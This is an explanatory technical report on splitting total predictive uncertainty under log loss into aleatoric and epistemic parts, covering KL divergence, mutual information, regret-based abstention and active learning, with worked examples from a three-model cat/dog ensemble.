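# Total and epistemic uncertainty under log loss: the entropy of the averaged prediction and the average KL divergence from it

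## Log loss, entropy, divergence and a spread of predictions

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that measures how uncertain a prediction is. This is useful when errors matter and someone can act on the doubt. For example, a hospital can pass a doubtful scan to a radiologist, and a laboratory can spend its labelling budget on the examples that would improve a model most. When several versions of a model each make a prediction for the same input, one family of measures takes the entropy of the averaged prediction as the total uncertainty. It splits that total into the average entropy of the separate predictions and a second part that measures how far they lie from their average. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, describe the entropy of the averaged prediction as the standard information-theoretic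 measure, but also report that it has critics. Both the total and its split follow from scoring predictions with log loss.

### Scoring one prediction

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of labels. Most classifiers return a probability for every label on the list, and these probabilities add up to one. A neural network computes them from its raw output scores with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentiated scores. The list of probabilities is the predictive distribution q, and q(y) is the probability of label y. When the only labels are "cat" and "dog", one number is enough to specify q, so "a prediction of 0.9" means 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog".

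Log loss, which machine-learning texts also call cross-entropy loss, charges a prediction according to the probability it gave to the label that occurred:

loss = −ln q(y)

A prediction of 0.9 for cat has a log loss of −ln 0.9 = 0.105 if the animal is a cat and −ln 0.1 = 2.303 if it is a dog. The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. The loss is zero when the model gives the correct label a probability of 1, rises by ln 2 = 0.693 each time that probability halves, and is infinite when it is zero. Over a set of independent examples, the total log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to all the observed labels together. Minimising it is therefore the same as maximum likelihood estimation, the most popular method of fitting probability distributions, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*.

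### What a forecaster should expect to pay

Before the label arrives, a forecaster can only work out the loss to expect. Suppose she believes that the photograph shows a cat with probability 0.9, and she announces 0.9. By her own reckoning she will pay 0.105 nine times in ten and 2.303 one time in ten, which averages 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325. This average is the entropy of her forecast. For any distribution p,

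H(p) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y)

where the sum runs over the labels. Entropy is zero when one label has probability 1. It is largest when all labels are equally likely, and with K labels that maximum is ln K, or 0.693 for two.

A forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.9 gets her lowest expected log loss, 0.325, by announcing 0.9. If she exaggerates and announces 0.99, her expected loss rises to 0.470. If she hedges and announces 0.7, it rises to 0.441. Whatever she believes, announcing that belief gives a lower expected loss than any other forecast. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by being dishonest, and they credit the log score to I. J. Good in 1952.

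Entropy describes how flat a distribution is, and it is also the smallest log loss that someone with those beliefs can expect. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) generalizes this by choosing the loss that matters, finding the best action under the current beliefs, and defining uncertainty as the expected loss of that action. This gives entropy for probabilistic predictions under log loss, and variance for a single guessed number under squared error. Entropy therefore follows from the choice of log loss, and a decision-maker who cares about a different loss would have reason to measure uncertainty differently.

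### When the labels come from somewhere else

Her reckoning depends on her beliefs being right. Suppose the photographs are so blurred that exactly half of those looking like this one show cats, while she goes on announcing 0.9. She still expects to pay 0.325 each time, but she actually pays 0.5 × 0.105 + 0.5 × 2.303 = 1.204 on average. This is the cross-entropy, the expected log loss of predicting q when labels come from p:

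CE(p, q) = −Σ p(y) ln q(y)

The first argument is always the source of the labels and the second is the prediction.

Even a forecaster who knew the source would pay something here, because no forecast of an even chance can do better than 0.693. The rest of the bill, 1.204 − 0.693 = 0.511, is the price of predicting 0.9 when 0.5 was correct. The name for this excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

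KL(p‖q) = CE(p, q) − H(p) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y)/q(y)]

The excess, KL(p‖q), is never negative. For any positive number x, ln x is at most x − 1. Setting x = q(y)/p(y) and averaging under p over the labels it can produce gives −KL(p‖q) ≤ Σ q(y) − Σ p(y) ≤ 0, with equality only when q and p are identical. Log loss is therefore strictly proper, meaning that when labels come from p, every other forecast has a higher expected loss than p. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, derive both Shannon's entropy and the KL divergence from the log score alone.

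KL divergence resembles a distance, but it is not symmetric. Suppose the two distributions in the example are swapped, so that nine photographs in ten show cats and the forecaster announces 0.5. Her loss is now 0.693 on every photograph, while the best possible forecast would have an average loss of 0.325. The divergence is the difference, 0.368, compared with 0.511 before the swap. It changes because the source of the labels determines how often each loss occurs. An overconfident forecast of 0.9 has a high loss on dogs, which make up half the photographs when the source is even, whereas an overcautious forecast of 0.5 never has a high loss on any label. In the extreme case, a forecast of 1.0 against an even source has infinite divergence, while a forecast of 0.5 against a source that produces only cats has a divergence of 0.693.

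Writers differ on the order of a divergence's arguments. Waghmare and Ziegel put the forecast first in their general notation, so their d(P, Q) under the log score is KL(Q‖P). In this report, the distribution that generates the labels comes first.

### From one prediction to many

Training normally gives a classifier one setting of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Finite data rarely single out one setting, and others may fit almost as well but give different predictions for a new input. Bayesian statistics keeps all the settings and gives each a weight. The weights start from a prior distribution, which expresses what seemed plausible before any data. Each setting's weight is then multiplied by the probability that the setting gives to the observed data, and the weights are rescaled to add up to one, which gives the posterior distribution.

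Suppose a coin's probability of heads is either 0.5 or 0.8, with equal prior weight on each, and three flips all come up heads. The first possibility gives this outcome probability 0.5³ = 0.125 and the second 0.8³ = 0.512, so the posterior weights are 0.196 and 0.804. To predict the next flip, the Bayesian averages the two candidate predictions with these weights, which gives 0.196 × 0.5 + 0.804 × 0.8 = 0.741. This is the probability of heads for someone who does not know the coin's bias, which is still either 0.5 or 0.8.

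The same average for a classifier is the mixture, written p̄. If θ stands for a parameter setting and p_θ for the prediction that this setting gives for the input at hand, then

p̄(y) = the posterior average of p_θ(y)

Other names for it are the posterior predictive distribution and the Bayesian model average. The average is over probabilities, label by label.

Nobody can compute a neural network's posterior exactly, except in the simplest cases, as Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) explain in their survey of approximations, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*. One common approximation is an ensemble, a handful of separately trained models treated as draws from the posterior. The benchmark in *probly* (2026) builds an ensemble by training ten copies of a network from different random starting weights and on differently shuffled batches of data, then averaging their predicted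 probabilities with equal weight.

The stand-in is imperfect because the spread among ensemble members depends on how the members were trained, as Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) observe in *JUCAL*. Some researchers recommend giving each member its own random resample of the data, which increases the spread, while others recommend giving every member the full dataset. Batch size, learning rate and other settings also affect the spread, and practitioners usually choose them without considering it. A narrow spread may mean that the data are enough to determine the prediction, or only that the training procedure produces similar models.

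### Chance and ignorance

Averaging a spread of predictions into a mixture discards information, which is usually described with two terms from the philosophy of probability. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data could in principle remove. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber et al., 2023) traces the terms from Ian Hacking's 1975 work on the two meanings of probability, through engineering models, to machine learning in the 2010s.

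Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give each answer probability one half, as for the coin. They can remove their uncertainty about the word by looking it up in a dictionary (it means head), but no reference book will tell them how the coin will land. Most real predictions involve both kinds of uncertainty. If the coin above is in fact the 0.8 coin, a few hundred flips will put almost all the posterior weight on 0.8, leaving almost no doubt about which coin it is. The next flip will still have an entropy of 0.500, no matter how many flips came before it.

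The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on how the problem is set up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example with two classes that overlap when the model is given one feature of each example and separate cleanly when it is given two. With one feature, the uncertainty in the overlap is aleatoric because more examples would not remove it, but adding the second feature does. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore call the split a modelling convention, not a property of the data. Researchers also disagree about what "epistemic" should mean, even within a fixed model.

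Hüllermeier and Waegeman report the Bayesian argument that the source of the doubt may not matter to someone who must commit to a prediction now. It starts to matter when there is another option, such as declining to answer or collecting more data. For example, more flips of a coin known to be fair would be wasted effort, but consulting a dictionary would be worthwhile.

### Two pairs of models

Two ensembles of two models each show why the mixture alone cannot guide such a choice. In the first ensemble, one model gives "cat" probability 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. In the second, both models give it 0.5. Both mixtures give "cat" probability 0.5 and have entropy 0.693, the maximum for two labels, so a user who sees only the mixtures cannot tell the ensembles apart.

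The models in the first pair give fairly confident but conflicting answers, so at least one must be badly wrong about this photograph, and more training data might show which. The models in the second pair agree that the label is a toss-up, and if they are right, nothing will improve on that prediction. Heiss and colleagues compare the first case to several doctors who give a patient contradictory diagnoses, and the second to several doctors who all say that they cannot tell.

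The same problem occurs outside toy ensembles. In a simulation with three classes, *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (2026) compares an entropy score with a reference that runs from 0, where the label is fully determined, to 1, where all three classes are equally likely. The entropy is at its maximum at two test points, although the reference is 0.994 at one and 0 at the other.

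*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) uses the spread of predictions from an ensemble of five networks to choose which images to withhold from automatic triage. Its score grows as the five predictions for an image move apart. The researchers describe the score as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty and do not claim that it completely separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

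### Three models and one photograph

The calculations that follow all use one uneven example, which is more typical than either pair. Three equally weighted models give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for the same photograph. The mixture gives "cat" a probability of (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.1)/3 = 0.6.

| Prediction | Probability of "cat" | Probability of "dog" | Log loss if cat | Log loss if dog |
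|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| Second model | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.223 | 1.609 |
| Third model | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.303 | 0.105 |
| Mixture | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.511 | 0.916 |

Averaging the three models' probabilities gives a mixture whose loss is lower than the models' average loss for either label. If the animal is a cat, the mixture's loss is 0.511 and the models' average loss is 0.877; if it is a dog, the losses are 0.916 and 1.339. For each label, though, at least one model has a lower loss than the mixture. The mixture's entropy is 0.673, close to the 0.693 of an even chance, although none of the three models predicts close to even odds.

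## How log loss splits expected error into two terms

A forecaster who finds the three models equally plausible must announce a single probability for the photograph. Her expected loss depends on that probability and on which model is right. Averaging her expected loss over the three models shows which probability is best to announce and how much loss to expect from it. It also splits that loss into a part that would remain if she knew the right model and a part that would disappear.

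### If one setting is right

Suppose that the parameter setting θ is correct, so that labels for this input follow p_θ. A forecaster who announces q then expects to pay

CE(p_θ, q) = H(p_θ) + KL(p_θ‖q)

which is the definition of KL divergence rearranged. If the third model is right and she announces 0.9, for example, she expects to pay 2.083, of which 0.325 is entropy and 1.758 is divergence. If the first model is right, the same announcement costs her only the entropy, 0.325.

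### Averaging over the posterior

The forecaster cannot tell which case she is in, but the posterior gives her a weight for each. Let E_θ[…] stand for the posterior average, so that p̄(y) = E_θ[p_θ(y)]. The loss she should expect from announcing q is

E_θ[CE(p_θ, q)] = −E_θ[Σ p_θ(y) ln q(y)] = −Σ E_θ[p_θ(y)] ln q(y) = −Σ p̄(y) ln q(y) = CE(p̄, q)

The average can move inside the sum because she announces the same q whichever setting is right. For each label, ln q(y) is therefore fixed, and only p_θ(y) varies with θ. This makes cross-entropy linear in its first argument, the distribution that generates the labels.

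Grünwald and Dawid (2004) prove the same fact for any loss in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* by imagining a draw in two stages. The first stage picks a setting according to the weights, and the second draws a label from that setting's prediction. The resulting labels follow the mixture, and the loss depends only on the label and the announcement.

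In the three-model example, predicting 0.9 gives an expected log loss of 0.325 if the first model is right, 0.545 if the second is and 2.083 if the third is, which averages 0.984. Calculating the expected loss directly from the mixture's 0.6 gives the same value, 0.6 × 0.105 + 0.4 × 2.303 = 0.984.

### The best single prediction

Splitting the averaged cost in the usual way gives

CE(p̄, q) = H(p̄) + KL(p̄‖q)

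The first term does not depend on q, so the forecaster cannot change it. The second term is zero when q equals p̄ and positive otherwise. The mixture p̄ is therefore the best single prediction under log loss, and its expected loss is its entropy, H(p̄).

This is why we average the probabilities, even when no model agrees with the average. None of the three models gives "cat" a probability of 0.6, but announcing 0.6 still gives the lowest expected loss.

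### Dividing the entropy

The previous steps give two expressions for the expected loss of announcing q. One adds up the cost setting by setting, and the other uses only the mixture. They must be equal:

E_θ[H(p_θ)] + E_θ[KL(p_θ‖q)] = H(p̄) + KL(p̄‖q)

Setting q = p̄ removes the last divergence and leaves

H(p̄) = E_θ[H(p_θ)] + E_θ[KL(p_θ‖p̄)]

The left side is the total uncertainty. The right side is the sum of the aleatoric term, which is the average entropy of the separate predictions, and the epistemic term, which is their average KL divergence from the mixture. The epistemic term is also the mutual information between the label and the parameters. *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (Schweighofer, Aichberger et al., 2023) starts from the average of CE(p_θ, p̄) over the posterior and shows that it equals the mixture's entropy, which is the same identity in cross-entropy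 form.

KL divergence is never negative, so the mixture's entropy is at least the average entropy of the predictions in it. The two are equal only if every setting with positive weight makes the same prediction.

For the photograph, the first model's divergence from the mixture is

KL(0.9‖0.6) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226

and the other two follow in the same way.

| Model that is right | Entropy of its prediction | Its KL divergence from the mixture | Expected loss of announcing 0.6 |
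|---|---|---|---|
| First (0.9) | 0.325 | 0.226 | 0.551 |
| Second (0.8) | 0.500 | 0.092 | 0.592 |
| Third (0.1) | 0.325 | 0.551 | 0.876 |
| Average | 0.384 | 0.289 | 0.673 |

The bottom row shows that the aleatoric term, 0.384, and the epistemic term, 0.289, add up to the total, 0.673. The table contains 0.551 twice by coincidence. The third model, which disagrees with the other two, accounts for nearly two thirds of the epistemic term. The second model adds the most to the aleatoric term because it is the least confident, and the least to the epistemic term because it is closest to the mixture.

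The identity also distinguishes the two pairs of models whose mixtures both had an entropy of 0.693. For the pair that predicts 0.9 and 0.1, the aleatoric term is 0.325 and the epistemic term is 0.368. For the pair in which both models predict 0.5, the aleatoric term is 0.693 and the epistemic term is zero.

### The terms as losses

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, interpret each term as an amount that the forecaster expects to lose. For example, before she announces a prediction, someone might offer to tell her the correct setting, θ, but not the label.

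If she declines, her best announcement is the mixture, and her expected loss is the total uncertainty, 0.673 nats. If she accepts, she will announce the right model's prediction, and her expected loss will be that model's entropy. She does not yet know which model the informant will name, so she averages over the three and gets 0.384, the aleatoric term. The information is worth the difference to her, 0.289 nats, so she should refuse if the informant charges more.

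This difference is her expected regret. In *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, Franc and Paplham (2025) define regret as the loss of the prediction minus the loss of the prediction someone who knew θ would have made, and then average it over θ and the label. *From Risk to Uncertainty* (2024) uses the terms total risk, Bayes risk and excess risk for total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

Regret can be negative for a single label. Suppose the first model is right and the animal turns out to be a dog. The mixture's loss is 0.916, while someone who knew the right model and announced 0.9 would have a loss of 2.303, so the regret is −1.386. But under this model the animal is a dog only one time in ten. The other nine times, the mixture's loss is 0.511 and the model's is 0.105, so the regret is 0.405. The average regret is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 1.386 = 0.226, which is the first model's divergence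 from the mixture. Because it is a divergence, this average can never be negative.

Her actual regret also depends on which model is right. It is 0.226, 0.092 or 0.551 per photograph of this kind, and never the posterior average of 0.289. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this realized regret from its posterior average, the only one of the two that someone who does not know θ can compute.

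A forecaster that may abstain can use expected regret to decide whether to answer. Franc and Paplham set a fixed penalty δ for abstaining and penalize a predictor by its regret when it answers. They prove that the best policy announces p̄ if the epistemic term is at most δ and abstains otherwise. With δ = 0.2, this policy abstains for the pair of models that predict 0.9 and 0.1, whose epistemic term is 0.368, and answers for the pair that both predict 0.5. If the penalty for answering is the full loss instead, the predictor should compare δ with the total uncertainty, and would treat the two pairs alike.

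A forecaster judged on the full loss has a reason to abstain just because an input is noisy, but one judged on regret does not, since a perfectly informed forecaster would do no better on that input. The appropriate rule therefore depends on the consequences of a wrong answer and can't be determined from the identity alone.

### The regret of any other prediction

The derivation also covers forecasters who announce something other than the mixture. Subtracting the average entropy from both sides of the equation that holds for every q gives

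E_θ[KL(p_θ‖q)] = E_θ[KL(p_θ‖p̄)] + KL(p̄‖q)

The left side is the expected regret of announcing q. It equals the epistemic term plus the divergence of q from the mixture p̄. Announcing p̄ makes the divergence zero, so the epistemic term is the smallest expected regret the forecaster can achieve.

| Announced probability of "cat" | Expected loss | Expected regret | Epistemic term | KL(p̄‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
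| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.310 | 0.289 | 0.020 |
| 0.6 (the mixture) | 0.673 | 0.289 | 0.289 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.696 | 0.312 | 0.289 | 0.023 |
| 0.8 | 0.778 | 0.394 | 0.289 | 0.105 |
| 0.9 | 0.984 | 0.601 | 0.289 | 0.311 |

Each figure is rounded separately, so some sums differ in the last digit. Moving the prediction from the mixture's 0.6 to 0.5 or 0.7 adds only about 0.02 to the expected regret. The regret then rises quickly, and a forecaster who adopts the first model's 0.9 has more than twice the unavoidable regret. Anyone who trains a single network and uses its prediction is in the same position, but normally has no mixture to compare it with.

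Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, prove a general version for losses that take the form of a Bregman divergence, a family that includes KL divergence and squared distance. They split the expected loss of whatever prediction a user deploys into three parts:

- the Bayes error, which is the aleatoric term
- the generalized variance, which is the epistemic term
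- the deployment gap, which is the divergence of the deployed prediction from the mixture

The word "variance" is apt because squared error splits in a similar way. The mean squared distance of some numbers from any point equals their variance plus the squared distance from their mean to that point. For example, the numbers 1, 2 and 6 have mean 3 and variance 14/3. Their mean squared distance from 5 is 26/3, which is 14/3 plus 2². Under log loss, the mixture replaces the mean and KL divergence replaces squared distance.

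The first two parts do not depend on the prediction q, so the same q minimises both expected loss and expected regret. The two differ only by the loss of the fully informed forecaster, which does not vary with q. Franc and Paplham use this equivalence in their proof.

### The assumptions behind the reading

The identity holds algebraically for any list of distributions and any weights that add up to one. Interpreting its terms as losses that the forecaster should expect requires further assumptions.

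The labels must follow p_θ for some θ that the posterior includes. In *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023) explicitly assume that the chosen class of models can represent the process that produced the data, and they describe this assumption as common and often necessary. Suppose instead that 30 per cent of photographs like this one show cats, which none of the three models predicts. A forecaster who announces 0.6 then has an average log loss of 0.795, not the 0.673 she expected. The informant could not have told her the right θ either, because none of the three models is right.

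The weights must also express how plausible each setting is given the data. Wizgall and colleagues therefore distinguish the reference posterior from the estimator's posterior. The reference posterior follows from the true data-generating process and the observed sample, and the estimator's posterior is whatever spread of predictions a training method produces. The two are certain to match only under exact Bayesian inference with the correct prior and noise model.

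Suppose that the reference posterior gives the three models weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the ensemble weights them equally. The reference mixture is then 0.79, but the user still deploys 0.6. The expected loss is 0.596, which consists of a Bayes error of 0.378, a generalized variance of 0.136 and a deployment gap of 0.082. The ensemble's own estimates are 0.673 for total uncertainty, 0.384 for aleatoric and 0.289 for epistemic, so here it overstates both the loss and the regret. With some other weights it would understate them, and the user can't tell which from the three predictions alone. If all the members underfit in the same way, their predictions agree and the epistemic term is near zero. The error from underfitting is then all in the deployment gap, which can't be computed from the ensemble alone.

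Finally, θ must be the only link between the training data and the new label. Once the forecaster knows θ and the input, the training data must give her no further information about the label. Without this condition, the first step of the derivation fails, because it assumed that labels follow p_θ whatever the training data contain. Suppose the training set holds another photograph of the same animal, taken a second earlier and labeled "cat". Someone who notices the match can give "cat" a probability near 1 and incur almost no loss, although all three models give it a lower probability and their mixture has an entropy of 0.673. H(p̄) would then no longer be the smallest expected loss that the available information allows.

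Franc and Paplham also assume that the distribution of inputs does not depend on θ. Seeing a new unlabelled photograph therefore does not change how plausible each setting of θ is, so they can use the posterior from the training data unchanged.

### Uncertainty as the smallest expected loss

The idea of measuring uncertainty by a loss is older than its use in machine learning. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments*, DeGroot (1962) described uncertainty as a non-negative number assigned to each probability distribution an experimenter might hold over an unknown quantity. He defined the information in an experiment as the expected reduction in uncertainty. He left open how to assign the number, but suggested that when the experimenter has a set of actions with known losses, the loss function should determine it.

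Philip Dawid developed the connection in the 1990s, and Grünwald and Dawid give it in general form. For a loss L and an outcome distribution p,

H_L(p) = the smallest expected loss of any action when outcomes follow p

The generalized entropy H_L of a decision problem is the lowest expected loss achievable under given beliefs. Under log loss it is the ordinary entropy, so total uncertainty is H(p̄), where p̄ is the forecaster's prediction for the label averaged over θ. The epistemic term, H(p̄) − E_θ[H(p_θ)], is the information, in DeGroot's sense, from an experiment that reveals θ.

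This quantity is never negative, whatever the loss, and a graph for two labels shows why. The horizontal axis is the probability of "cat" and the vertical axis is expected loss. Each fixed announcement gives a straight line, because its expected loss is linear in the probability of "cat". The line for 0.6 runs from 0.916 at the left edge, where every animal is a dog, down to 0.511 at the right edge, where every animal is a cat. The entropy curve is the lower boundary of these lines, so it is concave, and each line touches it once, at the announced probability. The value of a concave curve at the average of several points is at least the average of its values at those points, so the entropy at 0.6 is higher than the average entropy at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Each model's KL divergence from the mixture is the vertical gap between the 0.6 line and the curve at that model's prediction.

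Grünwald and Dawid note that, conversely, any concave (downward-bending) function is the generalized entropy of some decision problem, under some regularity conditions. In economics, Frankel and Kamenica (2019) use a similar criterion in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*. They count a measure of uncertainty as valid if it equals the expected loss of utility from not knowing the true state in some decision problem, and they characterize all valid measures.

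A decision between two actions gives quite different values from log loss. Suppose that carrying an umbrella has a loss of 1 and getting wet has a loss of 4, and that two equally plausible forecasts put the probability of rain at 0.1 and 0.5. Their average is 0.3, so leaving the umbrella at home has an expected loss of 1.2, and carrying it is better, with a loss of 1. Someone who knew which forecast was right would leave it at home in the first case, with an expected loss of 0.4, and carry it in the second, with a loss of 1, for an average of 0.7. The total uncertainty of 1 therefore splits into 0.7 and an epistemic term of 0.3. If the forecasts had been 0.5 and 0.9, carrying the umbrella would have been best under both, and the epistemic term would have been zero despite the disagreement. Under log loss, the best probability to report changes whenever the belief changes, so any disagreement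 between the predictions makes the epistemic term positive.

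## Why the average divergence equals mutual information

The epistemic term, 0.289 nats for the three models and their photograph, is how much the forecaster would expect her loss to fall if someone told her which model was right. It is also how much she would expect to learn about which model is right if someone told her the label instead. Information theorists call this quantity the mutual information between the model and the label. Statisticians used it to plan experiments for decades before machine-learning researchers interpreted it as a kind of uncertainty.

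### One ratio behind every form

Mutual information measures how far two unknown quantities are from being independent. Here the two unknowns are the label Y and the parameter setting θ, while the input and the training data stay fixed. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, define it as the KL divergence between the joint distribution of the two and the product of their separate distributions:

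I(Y;θ) = the average of ln [p(θ, y) / (p(θ) p̄(y))]

In this formula, p(θ) is the posterior probability of the setting θ, and p(θ, y) is the probability that θ is right and the label is y. The average is over all pairs (θ, y), weighted by p(θ, y). If the label were independent of θ, the numerator and denominator would be equal for every pair, and the average would be zero.

Each pair has probability p(θ, y) = p(θ) p_θ(y), so the weight p(θ) cancels:

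p(θ, y) / (p(θ) p̄(y)) = p_θ(y) / p̄(y)

For a fixed θ, the average of ln [p_θ(y)/p̄(y)] over labels drawn from p_θ is KL(p_θ‖p̄), by the definition of KL divergence. Averaging over the posterior then gives

I(Y;θ) = E_θ[KL(p_θ‖p̄)]

which is the epistemic term. The epistemic term is also what remains of the mixture's entropy after subtracting the aleatoric term, so

I(Y;θ) = H(p̄) − E_θ[H(p_θ)]

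The three expressions are therefore one sum, grouped in different ways. For the photograph, the sum has six terms.

| Model and label | Probability of the pair | Ratio p_θ(y)/p̄(y) | Logarithm | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, cat | 0.300 | 1.500 | 0.405 | 0.122 |
| First, dog | 0.033 | 0.250 | −1.386 | −0.046 |
| Second, cat | 0.267 | 1.333 | 0.288 | 0.077 |
| Second, dog | 0.067 | 0.500 | −0.693 | −0.046 |
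| Third, cat | 0.033 | 0.167 | −1.792 | −0.060 |
| Third, dog | 0.300 | 2.250 | 0.811 | 0.243 |

The unrounded contributions add up to 0.289. Three of them are negative, as regret can be for a single label, but the two rows for each model add up to a third of that model's divergence from the mixture.

Shaker and Hüllermeier measure in bits, using base-2 logarithms as many papers in this literature do. Dividing nats by ln 2 converts them to bits, and 0.289 nats is 0.418 bits.

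### What one label reveals about the models

Bayes' rule gives the same ratio a second meaning. After a label y arrives, the new weight of a setting is its old weight multiplied by p_θ(y)/p̄(y). The ratio of 1.5 in the table's first row is therefore the factor by which "cat" raises the first model's weight. Putting p(θ | y)/p(θ) in place of p_θ(y)/p̄(y) and splitting the logarithm into ln p(θ | y) − ln p(θ) gives a form that concerns only the parameters:

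I(Y;θ) = H(θ) − E_y[H(θ | y)]

Here H(θ) is the entropy of the current weights, H(θ | y) is their entropy after observing label y, and E_y is the average over labels drawn from the mixture.

| | Before the label | After "cat" | After "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the first model (0.9) | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.083 |
| Weight of the second model (0.8) | 0.333 | 0.444 | 0.167 |
| Weight of the third model (0.1) | 0.333 | 0.056 | 0.750 |
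| Entropy of the weights | 1.099 | 0.868 | 0.721 |

The forecaster expects "cat" with probability 0.6 and "dog" with probability 0.4. Her expected entropy over the models after seeing the label is 0.6 × 0.868 + 0.4 × 0.721 = 0.809. The expected fall in entropy is 1.099 − 0.809 = 0.289 (computed before rounding), which equals the epistemic term. "Dog" is the more informative label because it leaves three quarters of the weight on one model, whereas "cat" nearly rules out the third model but hardly separates the other two.

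The entropy of the model weights can rise after a particular outcome, but its expected fall is never negative. Suppose there are two models. The first has weight 0.9 and gives "cat" probability 0.9, and the second has weight 0.1 and gives "cat" probability 0.1. If the animal is a dog, the weights become equal and their entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.693, so the forecaster is less sure which model to trust. If it is a cat, the entropy falls to 0.066. The mixture gives "cat" probability 0.82, so the expected fall is 0.146.

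The size of H(θ) alone matters little. Linander, Balabanov and colleagues (2022) point out in *Looking at the posterior* that a network's posterior may stay broad over irrelevant parameters, and that these do not add to the epistemic uncertainty at an input if its label would leave them as uncertain as before. For example, duplicating each of the three models gives six models with weight 1/6 each, which raises the entropy from 1.099 to 1.792. But the label cannot distinguish a model from its copy, so the entropy after either label also rises by ln 2, and the expected fall in entropy is still 0.289.

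The mutual information depends on which differences between models count as differences in θ. Suppose the first and second models differ only in a setting that nobody cares about, called a nuisance parameter. Averaging over it merges them into one model with weight 2/3 and a prediction of 0.85. The mutual information between the label and the remaining choice of model is 0.283. The other 0.007 of the original 0.289 came from the choice between 0.9 and 0.8, and it moves into the aleatoric term, so the total uncertainty is still 0.673. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) gives the general formula for leaving out nuisance parameters in this way.

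### The same quantity for an ensemble

With M trained models in place of a posterior, the averages become sums. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, note that the epistemic term is then a Jensen–Shannon divergence. In its original form, this divergence compares two distributions by averaging the KL divergence of each from their midpoint. The generalized version takes any number of distributions p_1, …, p_M with weights w_1, …, w_M that add up to one:

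JS = Σ w_m KL(p_m‖p̄) = H(p̄) − Σ w_m H(p_m), where p̄ = Σ w_m p_m

A plain ensemble uses w_m = 1/M.

Unlike a KL divergence between two models, the Jensen–Shannon divergence does not depend on the order of the distributions and is always finite. If one model gives "cat" probability 1 and another gives it 0.5, their KL divergence is infinite in one direction, but their Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.216. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is finite because the mixture gives every label at least w_m times the probability that model m gives it, so the ratio p_m(y)/p̄(y) is at most 1/w_m. In an ensemble of three equally weighted models, each member's KL divergence from the mixture is therefore at most ln 3 = 1.099.

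That ceiling is also the entropy of three equal weights because, in the parameter-side form, a label cannot remove more uncertainty about the models than there was. The epistemic term also cannot exceed the mixture's entropy, since the aleatoric term is never negative, so for two labels it is at most 0.693. An ensemble reaches 0.693 when half its members are certain of "cat" and the other half are certain of "dog". How well a few members approximate the whole posterior is a separate estimation question.

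### From planning experiments to measuring uncertainty

The parameter-side form came first. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley (1956) drew on Shannon's work to measure how much an experiment adds to the knowledge expressed by a prior distribution. He used the measure to design experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to make a decision. Six years later, DeGroot started from decisions and their losses, and the two approaches agree when the loss is log loss. According to Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, statisticians call the quantity Lindley's measure and use it widely, for instance to develop priors and find optimal designs.

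*Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection* (MacKay, 1992) applied the idea to machine learning, where the experiment is a request for one more measurement. It derives three criteria that differ in what the learner seeks information about, such as the parameters or the predictions at inputs of interest. MacKay warned that all three criteria assume the hypothesis space is correct, and that this might prove to be their main weakness. Reading the epistemic term as an expected loss requires the same assumption.

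In active learning, a learner has many unlabelled inputs but can label only a few. Houlsby and colleagues aim to reduce the entropy of the parameters as fast as possible. Choosing the best set of inputs is NP-hard (no known method solves such problems efficiently in general), so they choose one input at a time, the one with the largest expected reduction in entropy.

Computing that fall directly is awkward. Parameter entropies are hard to estimate in high dimensions, and for models with infinitely many parameters, such as Gaussian processes, they are not even well defined. The direct form also calls for a new posterior for every candidate input and every label it might receive, which for 1,000 photographs and two labels means 2,000 updates. Houlsby and colleagues therefore used the symmetry of mutual information to move the calculation to the labels. Their rule requests a label for the input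 x that maximises

H[y | x, D] − E_θ[H[y | x, θ]]

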